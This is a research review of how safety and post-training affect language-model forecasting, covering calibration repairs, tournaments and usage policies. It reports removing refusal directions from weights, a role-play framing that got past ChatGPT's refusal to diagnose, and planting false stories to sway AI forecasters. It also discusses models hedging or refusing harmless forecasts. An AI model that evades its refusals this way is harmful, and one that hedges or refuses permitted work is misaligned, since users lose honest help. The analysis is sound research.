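Size and post-training each made the epidemic forecasts worse, and together they did more damage than the two effects would suggest separately. For the smaller model, the typical series was almost unaffected and the harm fell on a large minority. For the larger one it reached the typical series. Sixteen steps ahead, there was hardly any difference. Some of the long-range errors were absurd. The simulated populations never exceeded a million people, but after dropping the most extreme tenth of results at each end, the post-trained 405B model still had an average CRPS of about 36 quadrillion. (The models saw bare numbers and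 could not have known the size of the population.)

In an earlier study that Merrill and colleagues cite, Gruver and colleagues (2023) also found that the chat version of Llama 2 had a worse CRPS than its base model. The prompt in the Llama 3.1 test was only a list of numbers, without instructions or chat markers. That format suits a base model, but a chat model doesn't normally receive anything like it, so part of the gap may reflect the unfamiliar format. However, the same format did little harm to the post-trained models when growth was steady.

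### Isolating safety training

A question about a list of infection counts is harmless to answer, so it's hard to see why refusal training would push the numbers up, and Merrill and colleagues don't claim that it did. They point out that a base Llama and its post-trained version differ in human feedback, instruction tuning, safety filtering and training on format all at once, and that Meta has not released the intermediate versions. The same limitation applies to Huang and colleagues' five pairs of models and to the eleven pairs in OptimismBench. Such comparisons often change the prompt as well, because base models need worked examples while assistants need instructions.

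Studies that compare training stages come somewhat closer to isolating the effect of safety training. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on culturally sensitive questions at successive stages of post-training. Refusals rose, but so did the average score of the answers that models did give, from 0.476 for base models to 0.658 for fully trained ones. Post-training therefore seems to have made models withhold knowledge rather than lose it. But each stage still mixes safety data with other training data, and the scores measure accuracy rather than calibration.

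Researchers who can't retrain a model can remove its refusals instead. They find the direction in the model's internal activations associated with refusing, then alter the weights so that the model can no longer use it. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) did this with four models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, to measure how much safety training reduces usefulness in different languages. The same method could serve as a first test of forecasts that takes little compute. If probabilities moved away from 50 percent after the refusals were removed, that would be good evidence that training had caused the hedging. If nothing changed, safety training could still be the cause, because the method leaves its other effects in place.

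OpenAI has already built models much closer to what is needed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which examines how narrow training on bad answers can produce broader misbehavior, describes a "helpful-only" GPT-4o that OpenAI trained on data without safety-related requests or refusals. This model isn't a perfect match for the ordinary GPT-4o, because OpenAI also rewarded it for answering every request, which might itself raise its confidence. Yuan and colleagues trained a more closely matched pair, but both models had the same amount of safety training. Neither paper reports calibration, and no published study appears to have scored a pair of this kind on resolved forecasting questions.

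Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 have public training recipes, so a well-funded outside group could run the missing experiment:

1. Train one assistant from the base model on the full recipe. Train a second on the same recipe with the refusal and caution examples replaced by an equal number of ordinary ones, in the preference data as well as the supervised data.
2. Repeat both runs with different random seeds, to learn how much two assistants differ when their data are the same.
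3. Test every version on the same news articles and resolved questions, counting refusals separately and comparing calibration, resolution and signed errors by topic. Include some forecasts of quantities, scored with the CRPS.

If both assistants were equally overconfident, the cause would be the base model or the rest of the training. If only the assistant trained on safety data gave probabilities too close to 50 percent, the 2024 hedging conjecture would have its first direct support.

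The comparison would need many questions. If the two assistants' forecasts typically differ by 10 points, their Brier scores on a single question would differ by roughly 0.1, in either direction. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.01, the researchers would need about (2.8 × 0.1 / 0.01)², or nearly 800 questions. They would need that many again for each topic they wanted to examine separately, and resolved questions about coups or epidemics are much harder to find than questions about share prices.

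## Restoring calibration in safety-trained models, and how they score today

A developer can improve a model's forecasts without knowing which part of its training damaged them. Platt scaling adjusts the probabilities after the model has given them. Other methods retrain the model on real outcomes, mix its weights with those of its base model, or estimate a probability from its internal activations. Retraining and mixing change the same weights that produce the model's refusals, so they could make the model less safe while improving its calibration, but researchers have seldom checked whether this happens.

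### Training on resolved questions

The most direct remedy is to reward a model for accurate probabilities. The model forecasts a probability f, and the reward is the negative Brier score, −(f − o)², where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO, a common training method, has the model forecast each question several times, then makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely.

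Suppose the model's four forecasts for a question are 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent. Training favors 70 and 80 if the event happens, and 50 and 60 if it doesn't. If events with similar evidence happen 70 percent of the time, the four forecasts receive average rewards of −0.25, −0.22, −0.21 and −0.22, so over many questions the model moves toward 70 percent.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a fairly small model on about 10,000 questions and tested it on 1,265 others from Polymarket. The best version had a Brier score of 0.199 and an expected calibration error of 0.067, compared with 0.151 and 0.043 for the market's prices. The published differences imply that the model's Brier score was 0.215 before this training, so the training closed about a quarter of the gap to the market. They also imply a Brier score of 0.202 for OpenAI's o1. An ensemble version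 of the trained model beat o1 by a statistically significant margin, although o1 is probably ten to a hundred times larger.

Other groups have reported similar gains. In a review of its own analyses and about 80 outside sources, Metaculus (2026) reports that Foresight-32B scored 0.179 on held-out Metaculus questions, compared with 0.211 for a much larger Qwen model that was only prompted. Metaculus found that outcome training can bring small open models close to the previous generation of commercial ones, but cautions that some of these results come from private tests on questions that had already resolved.

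Such tests can overstate a model's forecasting ability. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date became associated with politics only in 2021. They also point out that a model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. *FutureWorld* (2026) avoids the problem by training an agent on questions that are still open. The agent searched for evidence, made forecasts, and received rewards once the outcomes were known. After eight consecutive days of training, the developers tested each day's version on the same 500 questions and found that the forecasts had improved.

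Open-ended questions need a different reward. OpenForesight, a public dataset with about 52,000 training questions, asks a model for a short answer, such as a name, and the probability that this answer is right. With the Brier reward alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0 percent confidence. A method by Damani and colleagues, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* describes, therefore adds a reward for being right. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the simplest version is

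reward = y − (q − y)²

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states probability q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that adding the Brier term improves both accuracy and calibration. It also warns that rewarding a forecast for a single outcome can teach a model to produce reasoning that merely rationalizes what happened.

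Forecasting training could make a model's refusals better or worse. FutureWorld gives any reply without a valid probability a reward of −1, the same as for claiming certainty about an event that doesn't happen. A 50 percent forecast earns −0.25, so the model learns to answer every question. That helps if it has been refusing harmless forecasts. But the habit of answering could spread to other prompts, as over-refusal does, and make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. The reported results for these forecasting models cover accuracy and calibration, so they don't show whether the safety training survived.

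### Blending a model with its base model

Anyone who has the weights of both a base model and its post-trained version can mix them without further training. Each weight in the blend is

(1 − λ) × base weight + λ × post-trained weight

where λ runs from 0 (the base model) to 1 (the assistant). Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, mostly used a variant that interpolates along an arc instead of a straight line, with almost identical results. They tested Gemma, Qwen and Llama models on multiple-choice questions. For Gemma-3-12B, the table gives accuracy and calibration error on a hard knowledge test with up to ten options per question, then scores for following instructions and for safety.

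| Share of assistant (λ) | Accuracy | Calibration error | Instruction following | Toxicity safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (assistant) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

An even blend halves the calibration error and is more accurate than either original model, but it loses much of the assistant's ability to follow instructions. A blend weighted 90 percent toward the assistant follows instructions almost as well as the assistant, but it recovers only a fifth of the lost calibration and loses about two thirds of the assistant's gain on the safety test.

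That trade looks poor, but the safety score is a rough measure. It hardly changes between the base model and the even blend, which suggests that the test has hit a floor, so it may not track how much toxic text each blend would write. Scores on the other safety test, which measures hazardous knowledge, changed little, but a model can know how to make a weapon and still refuse to explain it, and neither test counted refusals.

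Hu and colleagues argue that blending adds no new risk, because any blend is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B don't quite support this. On the toxicity test, where higher scores are safer, the base model scored 60.3 and every blend scored between 57.8 and 59.3, though differences this small may be noise. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that has never released its base model.

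None of the tests involved forecasting events. The closest was SimBench, in which a model predicts how groups of people will answer questions. The best blend scored 20.4, the assistant 18.2 and the base model 7.7. Blending also can't show whether safety training caused the overconfidence, because it weakens the effects of all post-training at once.

### Using the base model as a reference

A base model can also help correct its successor without changing the successor's weights. The correction, temperature scaling, divides the scores a model gives to the possible answers by a number τ before converting them into probabilities. With two options, this is the same as Platt scaling with a slope of 1/τ and no constant. If τ is 2, 95 percent confidence becomes 81 percent.

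Choosing τ normally requires questions with known answers. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the base model's confidence on unlabeled questions as the target. This works well when the base and post-trained models choose the same answer, because post-training has then usually raised the model's confidence without changing how it reaches the answer.

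When the models disagree, copying the base model's confidence would make the assistant underconfident in an answer that may be better than the base model's. For those questions, the method finds the layer where the two models' predictions diverge. It then compares how evenly each model builds support for its answer over the remaining layers, and picks a τ that makes the assistant's pattern more like the base model's. The method must use the same τ whether the models agree or disagree. The table compares its calibration error with that of a simpler method that uses only the questions on which the models agree.

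| Model | Uncorrected | Agreed questions only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 |

For Qwen2.5-14B, the result was almost as good as the 0.023 from a temperature fitted to the correct answers. Accuracy doesn't change, because the options stay in the same order.

Luo and colleagues' main results measure only calibration, but their method protects safety training better than blending does. It doesn't change the weights, so refusals shouldn't change either, as long as developers use τ only to compute the reported confidence. If they also used it to generate text, replies would become more random.

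The method has been shown to work only on multiple-choice questions. For a yes-or-no forecast, it could correct the probability of the token "Yes", but most forecasting systems use the number the model writes after reasoning, which this temperature doesn't affect. The correction also assumes that the base model is well calibrated on the questions being asked, and results on exam questions don't show that it is well calibrated on forecasts.

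### Reading a probability from the activations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, published in July 2026, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer to a forecasting question would turn out right. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on OpenForesight. Even after outcome training, the model was overconfident. Answers to which it assigned a 93 percent probability were right 70 percent of the time, and those it put at 75 percent were right only 44 percent of the time.

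The probe was better calibrated, with an error of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated confidence. The researchers ran the same comparison on two general models whose weights they did not change. As before, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
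| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

For Eternis-Forecaster, the result suggests that the model converted its confidence into numbers poorly, rather than that it had hidden knowledge. The probe and the stated confidence were equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the probe had no better information overall. Its probabilities were better calibrated because it was fitted to thousands of graded answers. A formula that lowered the model's 93 percent to 70 and its 75 percent to 44 might have done about as well.

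The GLM models are a harder case because the probe also separated their right answers from wrong ones better than their stated confidence did. Some of that advantage came from reasoning in which the model had already written its answer or a probability. After the researchers removed those cases, the advantage was no longer statistically significant for GLM-4.7-Flash, but it remained for GLM-4.5-Air, at 0.110. So GLM-4.5-Air's activations contain information about its likely errors that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

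This doesn't show that training suppressed the information. A probe can learn, for example, that the model usually gets questions about sports results wrong, because the activations encode the topic. The model itself may never have learned to link that topic to its own accuracy. Testing for suppression would again require models with and without safety training, which the study didn't have. In Eternis-Forecaster, the stated numbers were also too confident, whereas the suppression that critics of safety training suspect would make them too cautious.

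In a separate experiment, the researchers measured how much the written reasoning contributes by giving a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer immediately. On 67 percent of the test questions, it gave the same answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its stated confidence was strongly correlated with its confidence after reasoning (a rank correlation of 0.90). Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time.

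Any caution or overconfidence in these models, then, is mostly in place before they start reasoning. Researchers in the debate over hedging sometimes quote a model's reasoning to explain its final number, and this finding makes such quotes weaker evidence. The 8B model's reasoning also didn't reliably show what had influenced its forecasts. When the researchers removed a news article that had clearly affected a forecast, the written reasoning showed no change in 23 percent of cases.

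The finding may not extend to stronger models. In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1 rose from 4.6 to 11.3 points per question. Those bots worked on live questions and had to produce probabilities for several types of outcome, so extra reasoning may be more useful there.

A probe only reads activations, so it can't change what the model refuses or writes. Forced answering, however, supplies the opening of the model's reply, which could lead the model to answer when it would otherwise have refused. The experiments measured accuracy, calibration and the honesty of the reasoning, but did not test for this effect on refusals.

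### Bots against professionals

Tournaments on open questions best show what safety-trained models can now do, because the outcomes don't exist when the forecasts are made. Metaculus has run a series of them since 2024 under the name FutureEval. Developers enter bots that gather news, query one or more language models and submit forecasts automatically. Ten professional forecasters with strong records on the site answer some of the same questions, and their forecasts are hidden from the bots.

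To compare the two groups, Metaculus first ranks the bots on questions that the professionals didn't answer, which prevents it from picking the luckiest bots on the shared ones. The ten best form a team. On a yes-or-no question the team's forecast is the median, and its score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for the actual outcome / professionals' probability for it)

A score of 0 means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The last column converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would typically have given to an outcome the professionals put at 80 percent.

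| Season | Average score of bot team | Equivalent to professionals' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 80% |

The summer figures come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but either side could still have been somewhat better, because the p-value implies a 95 percent interval from roughly −7 to +6. The four best individuals were still all professionals, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result describes the best bots, not typical ones.

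The seasons aren't strictly comparable. Metaculus notes that the 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and that the professionals tend to lead by more on other types, which may partly explain why the bots seemed to fall back in 2025. In spring 2026, however, Metaculus found the bots 2.5 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 3.5 ahead on numerical ones, although the samples were small. The professionals had the better forecast on 64 percent of all questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

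An average score doesn't separate calibration from resolution, but Metaculus compared bots with professionals on each in the third quarter of 2024 and found the bot team worse on both. The bots were also less consistent. When a question had two parts that together made up the whole, the bots' probabilities for the parts added up to 1.24 times their probability for the whole, compared with 1.02 times for the professionals.

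Metaculus reported that one quarter later, the top bot and the professionals were both well calibrated. The professionals were more accurate because their forecasts had better resolution, which the bot could not have gained through recalibration. Other bots still had calibration errors. When Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts from the first half of 2025, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions improved by 0.016.

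The underlying models are ordinary commercial models with their safety training in place. The ten outside developers with the best results among those who answered a survey about the spring 2026 season all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus also ran 65 bots of its own with the same prompt and different models. The best used GPT-5.1, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and o3, with models from DeepSeek and xAI close behind. These companies have different safety policies, but their models' scores overlap within the margin of error. The comparison is too crude to detect a small effect of policy because the models also differ in ability.

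### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters instead of Metaculus's professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The best system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median (p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters by May on questions drawn from data series. By July, Cassi's system had become the first named system to rank ahead of them on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

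The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, when superforecasters last took part in ForecastBench. They answered different questions from today's systems, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare the two. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company grew out of the tournament-winning project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in doing so. *Not So Fast* objects that some of the market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from databases. It also argues that nobody has established whether the leading systems forecast independently or repackage market prices.

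The second objection matters more for the question of safety training, because a system that copies a well-calibrated market will be well calibrated no matter how much its model would have hedged on its own. Paleka and colleagues raise the same problem for any benchmark built from public forecasting sites, where people may have been posting probabilities and reasons for years. FutureEval has less of this problem because Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts and, in spring 2026, opened each bot question for only an hour and a half. A bot could still look for similar questions elsewhere.

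The results of a third contest are consistent with those of the other two. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, where they compete with the public. De Neufville works with a company that builds one of the competing systems, but the leaderboard is public. A year earlier, he had argued that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

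### How large a loss could remain

Safety-trained models now forecast about as well as some of the best human forecasters. This rules out the strongest worry about safety training, that it leaves models unable to forecast well. If the training once seriously damaged forecasting, developers can evidently avoid or repair the damage.

A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the bots matched the professionals in every way except that they hedged. If they gave 60 percent whenever the true probability was 80 percent, they would lose about 9 points per question, and the summer tournament would probably have shown it. If they gave 70 percent, they would lose 2.6 points, well within the margin of error.

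Even that calculation assumes that the models would have matched the professionals without safety training, and they might have done better. If GPT-5.4 could have beaten the professionals by 5 points without safety training, and the training made it 5 points worse, the result would be a tie. A very large hidden loss seems unlikely, because the unconstrained model would have to be far better than a team of ten professionals, but the tournaments can't rule it out. More tournament questions would narrow the margin of error, but they would still compare the model with a human team rather than with an unconstrained version of itself.

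The bots' developers also correct for these faults. According to Metaculus, 86 percent of the prizewinners in the fall 2025 tournament combined several forecasts, and 38 percent capped extreme probabilities. Some systems, including the AIA Forecaster, apply Platt scaling. A tournament score therefore measures the model's forecasts after such corrections, so a bot could be well calibrated even if its underlying model hedged badly.

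### What a chat user receives

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes an AI superforecaster as usually a frontier model plus a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a long research process. This process is slower and more expensive than ordinary chat, which includes little of it. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 tournament, runs several research services in parallel, takes screenshots of the pages that will settle a question, and combines repeated forecasts.

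Metaculus found that prizewinners in fall 2025 made a median of about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for other entrants, and that the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question. The five best bots with scaffolds beat the plain version of their model by 5 to 11 points per question. Metaculus equates that gain with roughly nine months of progress in the models themselves.

Much of the benefit probably comes from finding the right information. Eternis-Forecaster 8B was right 86 to 94 percent of the time when the articles in its prompt mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33 percent of the time when they didn't, a gap that better calibration can't make up for. A chatbot that answers from memory, or after one quick search, may therefore forecast much worse than a tournament bot that uses the same model, even if safety training has done no harm.

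Bots and chat users also face different constraints. A bot reaches the model through an API, usually without the system prompt that the company adds in its own app. The standard Metaculus prompt presents the task as a job interview for a professional forecaster and requires a final line with a percentage. A chat user may ask the same question without that framing, in an app whose instructions discourage confident recommendations and whose filters may block the topic. If the app declines or answers vaguely, the user has to notice and try again, whereas a bot can query another model automatically.

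Researchers could measure these differences by posing the same open questions on the same day to a company's chat app, the same model through the API, and a scaffolded bot built on that model. If the app and the API version had the same search tools and reasoning effort, the gap between their scores would show how much the product's instructions and filters worsen its forecasts. Comparing the API version with the bot would show how much the scaffold helps.

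## What restrictions on forecasting prevent and what they cost

AI companies' rules for their models seldom mention forecasts. Most of the rules forbid a use, such as placing bets or running a political campaign, but the model may still state a probability that someone could use for that purpose. Refusing to give the probability goes further than these rules, because it withholds the probability even from people who would use it for something permitted.

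### What the usage policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* cover most of the subjects on which people have complained about refused forecasts. The answers in the last column below follow from the wording of the rules, but neither company states them explicitly.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | May the model state a probability? |
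|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Bans use for real-money gambling | Doesn't name gambling, but bans illegal activity | Yes, though OpenAI's customers may not use it to bet |
| Elections | Bans campaigning, lobbying, interference and discouraging people from voting | Bans deception, false information and voter suppression | Yes |
| Law, medicine, investment | Bans tools that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is involved | Requires a qualified reviewer and disclosure for advice to individuals | Yes, but personal advice triggers the rules |
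| Credit, jobs, insurance, housing | Bans automated high-stakes actions without human review | Same requirements as for advice | Yes, with human review of any decision |
| Crimes by a particular person | Bans predictions based solely on traits or profiling | Bans predictive policing and suggesting decisions in criminal justice | Mostly no |

OpenAI's rule on advice was broader in October 2025, when it barred customers from using its services for the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that people could still ask ChatGPT legal, medical and financial questions and get answers. The current rule applies to "building or offering" tools that advise others, so it appears not to cover someone who asks about their own symptoms or savings.

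Anthropic's requirements apply when a model's output becomes a recommendation about a particular person. They don't cover general information or internal research, such as an analyst asking for the probability that a bond fund will lose money this year. But if an app is going to tell a customer to sell the fund, a qualified person has to review that recommendation first.

OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* lets even campaigns use the company's models to summarize polls and analyze trends for internal use. Estimating who will win from those polls is hard to distinguish from trend analysis. The same page prohibits using the models to work out which individual voters should get which message, which amounts to forecasting how a particular person will react.

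The rule most likely to affect professional forecasters is OpenAI's requirement of prior approval for intelligence and national security uses. Analysts like the Canadians whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored would need OpenAI's permission to do the same work with GPT models. OpenAI allows benchmarking but forbids using its models' outputs to train substitutes for them, which could stop a developer from training a rival model on GPT forecasts.

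The EU's AI Act, whose bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, or forecasts that concern no particular person, such as a forecast that burglaries in a city will rise next year. Predictions of reoffending that draw on more than profiling are legal but count as high-risk and are subject to requirements such as human oversight. OpenAI's policy repeats the prohibition almost word for word.

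### What developers tell models about uncertainty

A model's behavior depends less on the usage policy than on the documents that developers use to guide training. OpenAI uses the Model Spec, which it reorganized around five values on 29 October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Hedging conflicts with this value as clearly as overconfidence does.

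The new Spec also warns against paternalism. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage saying that a model undermines people's agency if it privately decides what they "really" want. He interprets OpenAI as saying that the model should warn users who are about to make a mistake, then let them make it. On that reading, a model may explain why a forecast is shaky, but it shouldn't withhold the forecast because the user might rely on it too much.

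The earlier Spec gives a documented reason why a chat user and a bot might get different answers from the same model. It ranks instructions by authority, which determines who can override them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, the weakest rank, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows context alone to override guidelines. "Provide information without giving regulated advice" has developer rank, so a company building on the API can explicitly switch it off, but a ChatGPT user can't. Mowshowitz found the hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version.

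Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The company counts deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty, and says that an unhelpful answer is not automatically safe.

Neither company has a written policy of hedging or of refusing forecasts in general, but that is weak evidence about how the models behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes.

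The documents also leave a lot to interpretation. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, gave 12 models more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, and the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 of them. In one request, a user wants a paragraph for a board meeting promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. This asks for a forecast with 100 percent probability, so a model can't both follow the instruction and be honest about the uncertainty. When three models judged whether answers complied with OpenAI's Spec, any two of them agreed only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers also found many unnecessary refusals when they compared two Claude 4 models, so a developer can commit to candor and still release a model that declines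 harmless questions.

### Voters

An election forecast might change the election. If voters hear that one candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning, some on both sides may decide that their votes don't matter. Parikh and colleagues found that when models declined to predict the 2024 exit polls, their responses often mentioned concerns about influencing voters.

Experiments that predate chatbots support the mechanism. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found in *Projecting Confidence* that people who saw a candidate's probability of winning became more certain of the outcome than people who saw the expected vote share. In a game where voting cost money, lopsided probabilities also made participants less willing to vote. Part of the problem is that both numbers are percentages and easy to confuse. A candidate expected to get 52 percent of the vote, with a typical error of 2 points, has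 about an 84 percent chance of winning, and a reader who mistakes the 84 percent for a vote share will expect a landslide.

A game with small stakes can't show how many votes a chatbot's forecast would change in a real election. Parikh and colleagues also cite experiments in which messages written by language models changed people's views on policy, but those are much better evidence for OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messaging than for a ban on giving probabilities. Voters can already look up polls, betting odds and professional forecasts, so a chatbot that refuses mostly sends them to another source, which may be no better at explaining the difference between a probability and a vote share.

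### Prediction markets

The worry about markets has become more practical now that AI forecasts are good enough to trade on. Alexander met a startup founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the system uses an OpenAI model, whether this breaks OpenAI's gambling rule depends on a legal dispute. Kalshi operates as a federally regulated exchange, but several US states have argued that its sports contracts are gambling.

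Trading on accurate forecasts makes prices more accurate, so it isn't manipulation. But many forecasting systems read market prices and news articles, so someone could buy contracts or plant false stories to shift a model's forecast, then profit when other traders follow it. Anthropic's policy has a rule against seeding the sources that AI systems draw on with content that misrepresents its origin, which fits the planting of false stories. Shared errors are another risk, because Spiro found that different models tend to err on the same questions in the same direction. If traders who hold 60 percent of the weight in a market all use models that are 10 points too high, and nobody bets against them, the price will be 6 points too high.

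Other people usually bet against traders who try to manipulate prices. In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) paid some participants to push prices up and found that prices remained as accurate as before, because the other traders allowed for it. The experiment didn't include traders who all rely on the same few models, so it is weaker evidence that markets would correct errors those models share. Refusing to give ordinary users a forecast would do little to prevent manipulation or shared errors, and it would leave the information with people who can pay for a specialized system.

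### Advice about health and money

People who ask a chatbot a medical, legal or financial question may act on the answer without consulting a professional. remio's *Decoding the New OpenAI Policy*, a blog post by a software company, describes a man in Ireland who asked ChatGPT about his difficulty swallowing and was told that cancer was "highly unlikely". He put off seeing a doctor and later learned that he had advanced esophageal cancer.

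A single secondhand case can't show how often this happens or whether the advice caused the delay, but it does show that advice can falsely reassure someone without giving a number. The phrase may have been accurate as a probability, in which case the mistake would be treating a low probability as a reason to wait. England's guideline for suspected cancer was based on urgent referral at a risk of about 3 percent, which most people would call highly unlikely.

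In 2023, Pham and Cunningham told ChatGPT-4 about a headache and blood in the urine and asked what the problem was. It declined to diagnose but told the user to contact a doctor or go to an emergency room immediately. When they asked for a scene from a play with the same symptoms, the fictional doctor mentioned infection, kidney stones and possibly cancer. The restriction was easy to get around, but the refusal was still the more useful reply for a patient because it included advice on what to do, without which it would have protected only the company.

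### Predictions about individuals

Forecasts about individuals raise a problem that better calibration doesn't solve. Suppose a tool sorts prisoners into a high-risk group, 60 percent of whom reoffend, and a low-risk group, 10 percent of whom do. The tool is perfectly calibrated for both population A and population B, which have 100 people each. In A, 40 people reoffend, and in B, 20 do.

| Population | Labeled high-risk | High-risk who don't reoffend | All who don't reoffend | Share of them labeled high-risk |
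|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 24 | 60 | 40% |
| B | 20 | 8 | 80 | 10% |

People in group A who would never reoffend are four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as those in group B. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that a calibrated score can't avoid such unequal errors when the groups reoffend at different rates, unless it predicts perfectly. The person being scored usually can't check the forecast, and if a court detains them because of it, nobody will find out whether it was right.

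*The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) found that a risk-scoring program used in American courts predicted reoffending correctly only about 65 percent of the time. The pooled guesses of people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were slightly more accurate. The program was not a language model. A rule against the prediction itself has the best justification when the subject is reoffending, because the harm falls on someone who never asked for the prediction.

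In its rules for other decisions about individuals, Anthropic recognizes that some errors are more harmful than others. It waives human review for certain wholly favorable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but still requires it for denials and partial approvals.

### Forecasts that help someone plan harm

A probability can help an attacker choose between options, just as it helps anyone else. An estimate of how likely a plan is to succeed, or to be noticed in time, could save trial and error or encourage someone who was undecided. Both companies ban help with violence and weapons in any form, so their policies already cover such estimates.

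A question's topic is a poor guide to whether a forecast would be dangerous. The probability that a country suffers a terrorist attack this year is useful to insurers, travelers and police, but gives an attacker almost nothing to act on. The dangerous questions are about what would happen if the user took a harmful action, and they usually include operational detail, like the request for a misfire probability that GPT-5 refused in OpenAI's safety research. A filter for alarming words will tend to block both kinds of question. It is hard to find public evidence that a model's forecast, rather than its technical instructions, has helped someone carry out an attack, so the case for this restriction rests on how bad the outcome could be.

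### What a wrong or missing forecast costs

Meteorologists use a simple model to estimate the value of forecasts. Suppose protecting a shipment from a storm costs 10, and an unprotected shipment hit by a storm loses 100. If the probability of a storm is p, the average loss without protection is 100p, so the owner should protect the shipment whenever p is above 10 percent. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss.

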